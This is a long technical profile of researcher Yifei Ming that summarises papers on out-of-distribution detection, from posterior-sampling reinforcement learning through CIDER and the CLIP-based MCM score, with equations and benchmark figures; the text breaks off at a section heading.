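# Yifei Ming: from a Wisconsin PhD on out-of-distribution detection to Salesforce AI Research

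## Ming's career, stated aims and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

Yifei (Alvin) Ming is a machine learning researcher at Salesforce AI Research, a division of the business-software company. Ming completed a PhD in computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2024, working on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ from the data a model learned from. Ming's later work on large language models covers, among other things, whether a model's answer agrees with the documents it is given and whether research agents cite their sources correctly.

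Ming was at Wisconsin by December 2020, when the earliest paper on Ming's publication list came out. Ming's homepage gives the dates of what followed. Ming began a summer internship at Adobe in May 2022, studying how models that process documents handle OOD inputs. An internship at Microsoft Research followed in June 2023, on spatial and mathematical reasoning in vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Ming took the final oral examination for the thesis, *Towards Reliable Foundation Models in the Open World* (2024), on 16 May 2024 and started the Salesforce job the same month. The homepage still listed that job on 30 March 2026. Ming's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, still listed Salesforce AI Research as an affiliation on 7 June 2026, though such listings can be out of date. Neither page lists a later employer.

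The bibliographic index ML Anthology lists twenty papers by Ming from 2021 to 2026. Yixuan (Sharon) Li, Ming's doctoral adviser, co-authored twelve of them. In the thesis acknowledgements, Ming credits Li with the introduction to reliable machine learning at the start of the PhD.

### What Ming has said about reliability and safety

On a 2024 homepage, Ming expressed a broad interest in "reliable machine learning that aligns with human values" and described a recurring question of how to make sure that machine learning systems perform reliably in the real world. In the thesis abstract from the same year, Ming wrote that foundation models (large models pre-trained on web-scale data, which others then adapt to many tasks) have inherent safety risks that can surface in financial services, autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. By March 2026, Ming had removed the phrase about human values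 from the homepage and described the work as agentic systems built with language models and "trustworthy AI", with a focus on training agents for tool use and deep research, on the limits of such systems, and on harder benchmarks.

The harms Ming names come from deployed products going wrong. Li, Ming's adviser, has linked the same technical problem to existential safety. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked why she cares about existential safety, she cited OOD inputs and gave the example of a medical system that encounters a disease missing from its training data. Ming does not necessarily share that view. A search found no talks, interviews or posts by Ming on AI risk or regulation.

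### A first paper from another field

In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling*, Fan and Ming (2020) studied how an agent should explore an environment whose rules it has to learn by trial and error, a topic unrelated to OOD detection. The paper appeared at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as an oral presentation. Ming's co-author, Ying Fan, was also at Wisconsin.

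In posterior sampling the agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. At the start of each episode it draws one environment from that distribution, acts as well as it can for that one until the episode ends, and then updates the distribution with what it observed. Theorists judge such a method by its regret, the reward lost by comparison with the best possible policy. Fan and Ming derived a bound on the average regret of order

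$$H^{3/2}\, d\, \sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $d$ the dimension of states and actions taken together, and $T$ the total number of steps. Because the bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The new part was the $H^{3/2}$. Earlier analyses for continuous spaces either left the dependence on episode length unclear or had it grow exponentially. They relied on a constant that limits how much expected future reward can change when the predicted next state is slightly off, and they simply assumed that such a constant existed. Fan and Ming derived it. If the noise in the environment is symmetric, two next-state distributions differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their means, and since the reward still to come is at most $H$ times the largest single reward, the constant grows only linearly in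 $H$.

Fan and Ming also built an algorithm that fits a Bayesian linear regression to features from the last hidden layer of a neural network, samples one model per episode and plans ahead with it. On simulated control tasks, including reaching and pushing with a seven-jointed arm, it learned from fewer samples than earlier model-based methods. The reported learning curves are averages of five runs, and Fan and Ming warned that the planning step might fail in higher dimensions.

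In *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) reuse the symmetric-noise idea and reach a better bound, linear in $H$. They also point out a gap in one of the original lemmas, which leaves the printed proof incomplete. Given the data from past episodes, the unknown dynamics at any fixed state follow a Gaussian distribution, and the proof assumes the same at the states the agent visits. But the dynamics help determine which states the agent visits, so the distribution there need not be Gaussian. The new theorem does not directly repair the old one, because it assumes a bounded kernel (the function that says how strongly the dynamics at two points are related), and the original theorem's linear kernel is unbounded on an unbounded state space. Posterior sampling reappeared in 2022, when Ming, Fan and Li applied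 it to OOD detection.

### New classes and new appearances

Standard machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Such inputs are called in-distribution (ID). The thesis distinguishes two ways this assumption fails and illustrates both with a model that filters offensive language on social media.

Suppose people invent new slang for an old insult. The wording has changed but the task has not, which Ming calls a covariate shift. The model should still classify the new wording correctly, which is the goal of OOD generalization. Now suppose a meme combines image and text in a way that fits none of the categories the model was trained on. This is a semantic shift, and the model should flag the input as unknown, which is the goal of OOD detection.

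An offensive meme of a new kind is a semantic shift only if the filter's classes are particular kinds of offensive content. If the only classes are offensive and harmless, the meme still belongs to the first, and the shift is covariate. The thesis formally defines OOD inputs in detection as those with labels outside the set of known labels, so what counts as OOD depends on the chosen list of classes as well as on the input. Medicine offers a clearer example, where X-rays from an unfamiliar machine are a covariate shift and a disease that no training label covers is a semantic one.

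### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

Li (2021), in *Making AI safe and reliable*, shows an object detector for self-driving cars that gives overconfident predictions for a helicopter and a cow. The cause lies partly in the last step of the network. For each input $x$ a classifier with $K$ classes computes one number per class, the logit $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

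$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Softmax probabilities always add up to one. A classifier of handwritten digits cannot assign probability to "none of these", so given a photograph of a cat, it must divide all the probability among the ten digits. It could in principle divide it equally, but it seldom does. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential grows so fast that it turns a modest lead in one logit into a large lead in probability. With three classes, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the top class 79%, and logits of 5, 0 and 0 give it 99%. When they fed random noise into a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on real digits that it got wrong.

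Training does not correct this, since the usual loss only rewards separating the known classes from one another. In a 2022 talk, *Detecting Data Distributional Shift*, Li showed three clusters of points that a trained model separates perfectly. The model's confidence stays high even far from all three clusters.

### From classifier to detector

A detector needs only a score $S(x)$ that tends to be higher for ID inputs, and a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \ge \lambda$, the input passes as ID; otherwise the detector flags it as OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the largest softmax probability as the score. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD data.

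The field's main measure, FPR95, uses that convention. It is the share of OOD inputs that wrongly pass when 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. For example, if a threshold that passes 950 of 1,000 ID images also passes 300 of 1,000 OOD images, FPR95 is 30%.

The second measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The same 2,000 images form a million ID–OOD pairs, and if the ID image has the higher score in 900,000 of them, AUROC is 90%. Guessing gives 50%. The baseline does fairly well on the noise images, with an AUROC of 90%. Their average confidence of 91% is far too high to be a sensible probability, but it still helps to rank the images because it is usually lower than the confidence on real digits.

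Neither number measures how well a detector would perform in use, where OOD inputs may be rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and FPR95 is 30%. The detector catches 70 of them but also flags 495 ordinary inputs, so about seven in eight flags are false alarms.

### What Li had done before Ming's papers

Li finished a PhD at Cornell in 2017 and was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, according to her University of Wisconsin–Madison page. She also worked as a research scientist at Facebook. MIT Technology Review, which honoured her in 2023, calls her a pioneer of OOD detection and credits her with one of the first such algorithms for deep networks.

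Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, an early detector from her Facebook period, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN makes two changes to the baseline. First, it divides all logits by a large constant, 1,000 in the main example, before the softmax. This makes the exponential nearly linear, so the score reflects how far the top logit is above the others on average. Second, it shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to raise it more for ID images than for OOD ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FPR95 on one set of unfamiliar images fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The drops were just as large with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, but more errors remained. On another image set, FPR95 fell from 82.2% to 44.3%, compared with a final 7.5% for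 the CIFAR-10 network. Liang and colleagues tuned both settings on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, which a deployed system would not have, though they report that the choice of tuning images mattered little.

By 2020 Li was at Wisconsin. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a paper she co-wrote, dropped the softmax probability altogether. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so logits of 10, 5 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 0 and 0. The overall level disappears, and the level carries information, because training tends to push it up for familiar inputs. The energy score keeps it:

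$$-E(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

For the two sets of logits above, this comes to about 10 and 5. For a real CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, the softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51.04% to 33.01% without retraining. On the house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%.

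These results came from small images and few classes. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the softmax baseline's FPR95 worsened from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. The energy score did only slightly better with 1,000 classes, at 71.03%.

To fix this, Huang and Li sorted the thousand classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gave each group its own softmax with an extra category called "others". A training photograph of a dog counts as "others" in every group except animals, so the network learns to reject images without any outside data. An OOD image should be classified as "others" in every group, so the detector takes the lowest "others" probability across the groups and flags the image if that probability is high. Average FPR95 was 39.97%, compared with 54.30%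 for the best competing method. It ranged from 9.28% on photographs of unfamiliar plants to 60.43% on images of textures, where Huang and Li's method did worse than that competitor.

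## Misleading backgrounds, chosen outliers and nearest neighbours, 2021 to 2022

Researchers had mostly tested the detectors described so far on images that differ from the training data in every respect, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A deployed model will also receive images of unfamiliar objects in familiar settings. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied that harder case in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2022, and Ming reprinted it as Appendix A of the thesis.

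### Familiar background, unknown object

The paper models an image as a combination of two sets of features:

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$$

The invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$ define the label. For a bird, they include its colour and the shape of its beak and claws. The environmental features $z_e$ belong to the setting, such as the water behind the bird. The process $\tau$ turns both into pixels. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a label and a feature that does not define it. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a network can do well in training by learning to recognize water.

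A spurious OOD input shows an object from outside the known classes in a familiar environment, such as a boat on a lake when the classes are waterbirds and landbirds. In a non-spurious OOD input, such as a cat indoors, the environment is unfamiliar too. Most standard benchmarks contain only non-spurious inputs.

The main experiment used Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, appear on backgrounds of water or land. The correlation $r$ is the share of each class that appears on its matching background, so at $r = 0.5$ the background carries no information about the bird. Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, at three values of $r$. They used photographs of land and water scenes as spurious OOD inputs, and house numbers and two other collections of scenes as non-spurious ones. They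 used the energy score as the detector.

If the network has learned to associate water with waterbirds, a photograph of a lake with no bird in it raises the waterbird logit. This also raises the energy score, so the photograph is classified as ID. The classifier's predictions are consistent with this explanation, since on average it labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

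Two more datasets test whether the problem extends beyond scenery. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell grey hair from non-grey hair, and the environment is the person's gender. Men make up 82.9% of the grey-haired images and women 82.9% of the others. The spurious OOD inputs are bald men, who count as OOD only because both classes require hair. The classifier labelled 86.5% of them as grey-haired.

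ColorMNIST consists of handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has two colours of its own, each appearing with probability $r$. When $r = 0.25$, digit and colour are uncorrelated; when $r = 0.45$, 90% of a digit's images have one of its two colours. The spurious OOD inputs are the digits 5 to 9 on red or green backgrounds.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for the energy score. The last column averages three OOD datasets.

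| Training set | $r$ | Spurious OOD | Non-spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.25 | 5.40 | 0.17 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.35 | 13.50 | 0.44 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.45 | 30.45 | 7.65 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 59.89 | 19.20 |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 74.22 | 37.35 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 74.39 | 51.32 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 70.18 | 12.05 |
| CelebA | 0.8 | 71.28 | 13.94 |

Spurious inputs are harder to detect in every row. The correlation has a clear effect on ColorMNIST, but on Waterbirds the rise in FPR95 from 59.89% to 74.39% is little more than one standard deviation across the four training runs (12 to 13 points), and on CelebA the change is well within the noise. About 60% of the empty scenes in Waterbirds passed as in-distribution even at $r = 0.5$, where the background could not help the network tell the birds apart. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than the correlation,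 perhaps the scenes' resemblance to the training images. The correlation had a larger effect on the non-spurious inputs, where FPR95 rose from 19% to 51%.

These problems barely showed in accuracy on ordinary test images. As $r$ rose, accuracy fell only from 96.93% to 94.67% on Waterbirds and stayed above 99.9% on ColorMNIST.

### Better scores, and a limit on retraining

Ming and colleagues then compared five scores at high correlation. The softmax baseline, ODIN and energy scores use only the network's outputs, while the Mahalanobis and Gram scores use its internal features. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's embeddings, the vectors the network uses to represent inputs. It then measures how far a new input's embedding lies from the nearest class centre, allowing for the spread of the class. The Gram score checks whether features inside the network occur together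 as they did for training images.

Methods that use internal features did much better on non-spurious inputs than methods that use only the model's outputs. On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, FPR95 was 47.53% for the softmax baseline, 0.80% for Mahalanobis and 0.65% for Gram. This is probably because the outputs keep only what separates the known classes from one another, while the embedding keeps more. For example, a house number can resemble a waterbird more than a landbird and still lie far from both in the embedding.

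The advantage shrank on spurious inputs. The Gram score did best on Waterbirds, at 58.25%, against 69.35% for Mahalanobis and 74.68% for the baseline. On ColorMNIST, Gram scored 4.33%. According to the paper's text, Mahalanobis gave the largest improvement on spurious inputs, but in its table Gram did better on these two datasets. Neither Gram nor Mahalanobis did well on CelebA, where the energy score was the best of the five at 71.28%. In a plot of the CelebA embeddings, images of bald men lie between the two hair-colour clusters and partly overlap them.

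Could a different training method stop the network from using the background? The paper's theorem gives a reason for doubt. It assumes two classes, Gaussian features and a linear classifier. Researchers on domain invariance look for a classifier that works equally well in every training environment, hoping that it will then have to ignore the environment. But if there are no more training environments than dimensions of environmental features, and the average features of the environments are linearly independent, there is always a direction $p$ in which the background predicts the label equally well everywhere. A classifier that uses this shortcut passes the invariance test. Given an input whose object carries no information about either class, it assigns class 1 the probability

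$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(2\beta\, p^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\eta$ the share of class 1 in the training data and $\beta$ a positive constant. The object has dropped out, and only the background $z_e$ remains. With equally common classes and $\beta = 1$, a background with $p^\top z_e = 1.5$ yields 95% confidence, and some background yields any confidence one cares to name. A classifier that used only the invariant features would give such an input 50%. The theorem proves that misleading inputs exist but not that they are common, and it concerns the classifier's confidence, so it leaves open whether a score based on embeddings could catch them.

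Experiments with five invariance methods gave similar results. The best of them, group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss on whichever combination of class and background the model handles worst. It lowered FPR95 on spurious inputs from 74.22% to 70.79% for Waterbirds and from 71.28% to 68.77% for CelebA, but these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Risk extrapolation made results on CelebA slightly worse. The methods were designed for a different task, OOD generalization, in which the model never has to reject an input.

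Waterbirds is still used for that original purpose. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses it to test classification under changed backgrounds. In *SpurLens* (2025), multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, also showed signs of relying on the background when asked whether a picture contained a waterbird. However, the artificial look of the images may explain some of the errors.

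Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adopted the division between spurious and non-spurious inputs and proposed a detector, SPROD, that needs no background labels. It first averages the embeddings of each class into a prototype and assigns every training image to the nearest one. A landbird image that is closest to the waterbird prototype was probably photographed against water, so SPROD gives each such group of misassigned images its own prototype. It then reassigns the images of each class among that class's prototypes and recomputes the averages. A new input's score is its distance to the nearest prototype.

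On five benchmarks with strong correlations, SPROD's average FPR95 was 49.1%, compared with 58.4% for the best of eleven other detectors. On Waterbirds, it accepted 4.7% of spurious inputs, compared with 89.2% for the energy score. On CelebA, every detector wrongly accepted at least 93.7% of the bald men, although Zohrabi and colleagues note that the dataset's labels are noisy. They also found that fine-tuning a pre-trained network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. Ming, Yin and Li had trained their networks this way, so some of the difficulty they measured may come from the fine-tuning.

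### POEM: choosing which outliers to train on

All the scores above work on a trained network. Outlier exposure instead trains the network on ID images together with a large auxiliary set of unrelated images, using a loss that penalizes confident predictions on the unrelated ones. Most of these outliers do little to improve the network, because they look nothing like the ID classes and it can already tell them apart. The useful ones lie close to the boundary between ID and OOD, but nobody knows in advance where that boundary is.

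Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, treated the choice of outliers as a problem of exploration and applied posterior sampling, the method of Fan and Ming's first paper. The paper appeared at ICML 2022. Each round of training, or epoch, runs as follows:

1. POEM keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries. Each boundary is a weight vector $w$ applied to the network's embedding $\phi(x)$, and POEM draws one at random.
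2. It takes a pool of 400,000 auxiliary images, here shrunken ImageNet photographs, and computes a boundary score for each:

$$\hat{G}(x) = -\left|w^\top \phi(x)\right|$$

3. The quantity inside the bars is the estimated log-odds that $x$ is an outlier. At zero the odds are even, so the highest scores belong to images closest to the sampled boundary. POEM keeps the top 50,000.
4. The network trains for one epoch on the ID images and the chosen outliers, with a loss that pushes their energy scores apart.
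5. The embeddings have now changed, so POEM updates its distribution over boundaries by Bayesian linear regression on features from the last four epochs, and the next round begins.

The random draw in the first step separates POEM from greedy methods such as NTOM, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021. A greedy method keeps choosing images near its current estimate of the boundary, even if that estimate is wrong. POEM's draws vary from round to round while its estimate is still uncertain, so the outliers it selects vary too. The draws vary less as evidence accumulates.

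With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the method's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets was 2.54%, compared with 4.38% for NTOM and 4.62% for energy training with random outliers. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 15.14%, 19.96% and 19.25%. The method's results were the best in the paper's 2022 comparison. Tripling the number of random outliers lowered energy training's CIFAR-100 figure only from 19.25% to 19.19%.

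When Ming and colleagues gave POEM the same loss as NTOM, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 17.11%, so better outlier selection accounts for roughly three of the five points gained over NTOM and the energy loss for the other two. FPR95 also varies widely around the average. For a published CIFAR-100 model, it was zero on two collections of scenes and 49.85% on a third, which consisted of cropped images.

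POEM took 10.3 hours to train, about twice as long as energy training with random outliers, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about one point lower than with ordinary training. It also needs a large and varied auxiliary set. Halving the pool of outliers raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 2.54% to 4.23%, which removes most of POEM's advantage over NTOM, although Ming and colleagues call the method insensitive to pool size. They acknowledge that synthesizing outliers may work better where suitable ones are scarce. Researchers have since synthesized outliers that discourage a network from relying on misleading backgrounds. Zohrabi and colleagues object that such methods typically require extensive training as well as the generated data.

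### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The third paper, also at ICML 2022, went back to finished networks and needs no outliers at all. Yiyou Sun, another Wisconsin researcher, was its first author. The Mahalanobis score assumes that the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real embeddings, and it rejected that assumption. Their detector, KNN, makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It scales the embedding of every training image to length one and stores it. For a new input it computes the scaled embedding $z^*$ and finds the $k$-th closest stored embedding, $z_{(k)}$. The score is the negative distance between them:

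$$S(x^*) = -\left\lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \right\rVert_2$$

An input far from its $k$-th neighbour scores below the threshold. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet.

The method fails without the scaling because ID images tend to have longer embeddings than OOD images, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. On ImageNet, scaling lowered FPR95 by 61 points.

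The main result compares KNN with a Mahalanobis detector on the same ImageNet network. Average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 38.47% for KNN and 63.24% for Mahalanobis. That network was trained for 700 epochs with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of each class together. With an ordinarily trained network, KNN's average rose to 54.68%, compared with 58.41% for the energy score. KNN's lead came entirely from images of textures, where it had 10.90% and energy had 53.72%. Energy did better on the other three datasets. KNN's good ImageNet result depends on the training as much as on the distance rule.

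The method needs a lot of memory in use. ImageNet has over a million training images, and each embedding has 2,048 numbers, so storing them all takes roughly ten gigabytes. The search adds little time, with each image taking 10.47 milliseconds in total, compared with 7.04 for the softmax baseline. When Sun and colleagues kept only a random 1% of the embeddings and reduced $k$ to 10, the extra time disappeared and FPR95 rose only to 39.18%.

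In the 2025 tests by Zohrabi and colleagues, KNN came second to SPROD, with an average AUROC of 80.3%. It nearly matched SPROD on Waterbirds, where its FPR95 was 4.8%. But on a benchmark with a hundred ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 77.4%, below the 83.1% of the softmax baseline from 2016, and on CelebA it was 54.5%, close to chance.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) offers an explanation for such uneven results. A detector is supposed to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a distance-based detector measures whether the input's features are unusual, and an output-based one measures whether the prediction has low confidence. The answers to these questions often coincide, but where they differ, the paper argues, the errors are irreducible. If a network gives a lake the same embedding with or without a bird, no distance rule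 can separate the two images, however many training examples it stores. Even when the features differ, the best way to measure distance depends on the OOD inputs, which the designer has not seen.

The argument is strongest for a fixed set of features. A different network's features may separate images that the first network's features do not, which would fit the finding that fine-tuning on Waterbirds tends to harm detection. But someone deploying a detector cannot easily tell in advance whether its features will separate the images. With the same network architecture, KNN detected about 95% of the empty scenes in Waterbirds but fewer than 6% of the bald men in CelebA.

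## Detection with embeddings and vision-language models, 2022 to 2024

KNN did best on a network trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which other researchers had designed for classification. Ming also worked on a loss designed for detection, which led to CIDER, the first method in the thesis. A second method, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), applies similar geometry to a model trained on images and text.

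### Embeddings on a unit sphere

The main chapters of the thesis scale embeddings to length one, as KNN does. All embeddings then lie on the surface of a sphere of radius one, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and only their direction matters. For two embeddings $z$ and $z'$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$z^\top z' = \cos\theta, \qquad \lVert z - z' \rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

A smaller distance therefore means a smaller angle and a higher cosine similarity, so all three rank neighbours in the same order. The distance is 1 at 60 degrees and about 1.41 at 90 degrees. The choice also suits current models, because contrastive training, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart, usually uses embeddings of length one.

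Ming uses this geometry to connect papers on different tasks. Part I of the thesis trains image embeddings, with CIDER for OOD detection and HYPO for OOD generalization. Part II covers MCM, fine-tuning and retrieval for vision-language models. In most of these chapters, each class has a prototype, a direction on the sphere that represents it, and the model compares an input with the prototypes by angle. Part III adds a study of documents and the paper on spurious correlations. POEM and KNN have no chapters of their own.

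### CIDER: tight classes, far apart

Ming, Yiyou Sun, Li and Ousmane Dia of Meta presented CIDER in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022), which appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

Suppose a network was trained on cats and dogs but not foxes. A fox looks somewhat like both, so its embedding will probably fall between the two classes. If the classes are close together, the embedding will be close to at least one of them. Moving the classes apart leaves a gap where a detector can flag the fox as unfamiliar.

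CIDER combines two losses. The compactness loss pulls each of the $N$ training images towards the prototype $\mu_{c(i)}$ of its own class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top \mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_i^\top \mu_j/\tau)}$$

The dispersion loss pushes the $C$ prototypes away from one another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{a=1}^{C} \log\left(\frac{\sum_{b \neq a} e^{\mu_a^\top \mu_b/\tau}}{C-1}\right)$$

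The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the closest prototypes dominate each sum. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$. Each prototype is a running average of its class's embeddings, rescaled to length one after every update. Minimizing the compactness loss is maximum likelihood estimation if each class's embeddings follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. At test time, CIDER uses the KNN score by default.

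Ming and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. In the table, separation is how much farther OOD images lie from their nearest prototype than ID images do, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Training loss | Between prototypes | Image to own prototype | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 67.17° | 24.53° | 12.04° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.50° | 22.08° | 29.86° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 42.51° |

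Compared with the contrastive loss, CIDER hardly tightened the classes but moved them 12 degrees further apart. Ten prototypes can be at most about 96 degrees apart on average, so the classes could not be separated much further.

On the harder CIFAR-100, average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 40.85% for CIDER, 60.22% for KNN with the supervised contrastive loss, and 70.72% for the energy score on an ordinary network. The size of the gain is uncertain, because a second table in the same paper lists an average of 46.89% for CIDER with KNN. The thesis reports a 13.33-point improvement over KNN, which matches the second figure. CIDER barely improved FPR95 on Places365, a scene dataset among the five, lowering it to 79.93% from 80.74% for KNN with the contrastive loss, while AUROC fell from 77.58% to 74.87%.

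The better embeddings helped the Mahalanobis score just as much, cutting its average FPR95 from 67.16% to 44.39%, compared with 46.89% for CIDER with KNN in the same table. Once training had shaped the classes, the score's Gaussian assumption, which Sun and colleagues had criticized, did little harm.

Ming and colleagues removed each loss in turn to find out which mattered. With compactness alone, the network classified 75.19% of CIFAR-100 images correctly and had an average AUROC of 85.67%. Adding dispersion left accuracy almost unchanged at 75.35% but raised average AUROC to 87.67%. With dispersion alone, accuracy was only 2.03%, because nothing tied the images to their classes.

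Ming and colleagues conclude that dispersion is the key to detection, but the CIFAR-100 evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the average. Adding dispersion raised AUROC from 85.75% to 96.33% on LSUN, another scene dataset, but lowered it on two of the other four datasets. Without LSUN, the average is 85.7% with compactness alone and 85.5% with both losses.

Ming also worked on out-of-distribution detection for object detectors, which have to judge each object in a picture separately. *SIREN*, a 2022 paper by Du, Gozum, Ming and colleagues, shaped the embeddings of objects in a similar way but without a dispersion loss.

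*HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, ICLR 2024) applies much the same idea to known classes in new settings. It pulls images of a class towards one prototype whatever environment they come from, so that a photograph and a sketch of a dog should receive similar embeddings. Bai and Ming contributed equally to the paper. In the PACS benchmark, the network trains on three of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and is tested on the fourth. HYPO's average accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 86.9% for the best competing loss and 85.5% for ordinary training. The gain was larger on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, where accuracy rose from 78.09% to 85.21%. On VLCS, a similar benchmark to PACS, HYPO's 78.2% was below the best competitor's 79.0%.

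### MCM: using class names as prototypes

CIDER requires training a network for each new set of classes. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by using CLIP, a vision-language model that Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained on 400 million image–text pairs to give a picture and its description embeddings that point in similar directions.

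Anyone can turn CLIP into a classifier by listing class names and choosing the one closest to the image. Like other classifiers, though, it has to choose a name even when none fits. MCM, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, adds a way to reject such images:

1. It puts each of the $K$ class names into a sentence, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and embeds the sentence. This embedding is the class prototype.
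2. It embeds the image and computes its cosine similarity $s_i$ with each prototype.
3. It applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the largest value:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

If the score falls below the threshold, MCM flags the image as OOD. The method is zero-shot, meaning it needs no training images of the known classes. It also changes what OOD means in practice, since a wolf is OOD if the list of known classes contains dogs but no wolves, even though CLIP has probably seen many wolves.

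Suppose there are three classes and the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the value used in most of the experiments. An image with similarities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 scores 0.356. An image with similarities 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20 scores 0.336, barely above the minimum of one third. A threshold between the two scores can separate the images despite the small gap.

### Why the softmax helps here

The softmax tends to harm detection in an ordinary classifier because it discards the overall level of the logits, but that level is less informative with CLIP. An image with similarities 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29 has the same largest similarity as the first image above, so a detector that used only the maximum would treat them alike. But no label fits this image much better than the others, which Ming and colleagues found to be typical of OOD inputs. The softmax scores the best match relative to the rest, which gives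 0.336 for this image.

The softmax temperature also affects how well the score separates known from OOD pictures. For classification, CLIP multiplies its similarities by about 100 before the softmax, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. Suppose a picture of a known class has similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.20 to three labels, and an OOD picture has 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20. At a temperature of 0.01, the known picture scores 0.73 and the OOD picture 0.79, although the known picture should score higher. At a temperature of 1, it does, with 0.345 against 0.338. A close second label lowers the score of a good match less at the higher temperature.

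Ming and colleagues also prove that, if the similarities of OOD inputs are nearly uniform, the softmax never raises the false-positive rate as long as the temperature exceeds a certain bound. For one ImageNet test they estimate the bound at 0.65, below the temperature of 1, but the estimate is sensitive to rounding. It uses a detection threshold of about 0.011, and a threshold of 0.0105, which rounds to the same number, would put the bound at about 1.25.

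The experiments are more convincing. With ImageNet's thousand classes as ID data, using the softmax instead of the largest similarity alone lowered average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 69.08% to 42.74%. With 20 classes, FPR95 fell from 13.93% to 2.60%. On an easy task with pet breeds as the known classes, the softmax did slightly worse, at 1.70% compared with 0.14%.

### How well MCM worked

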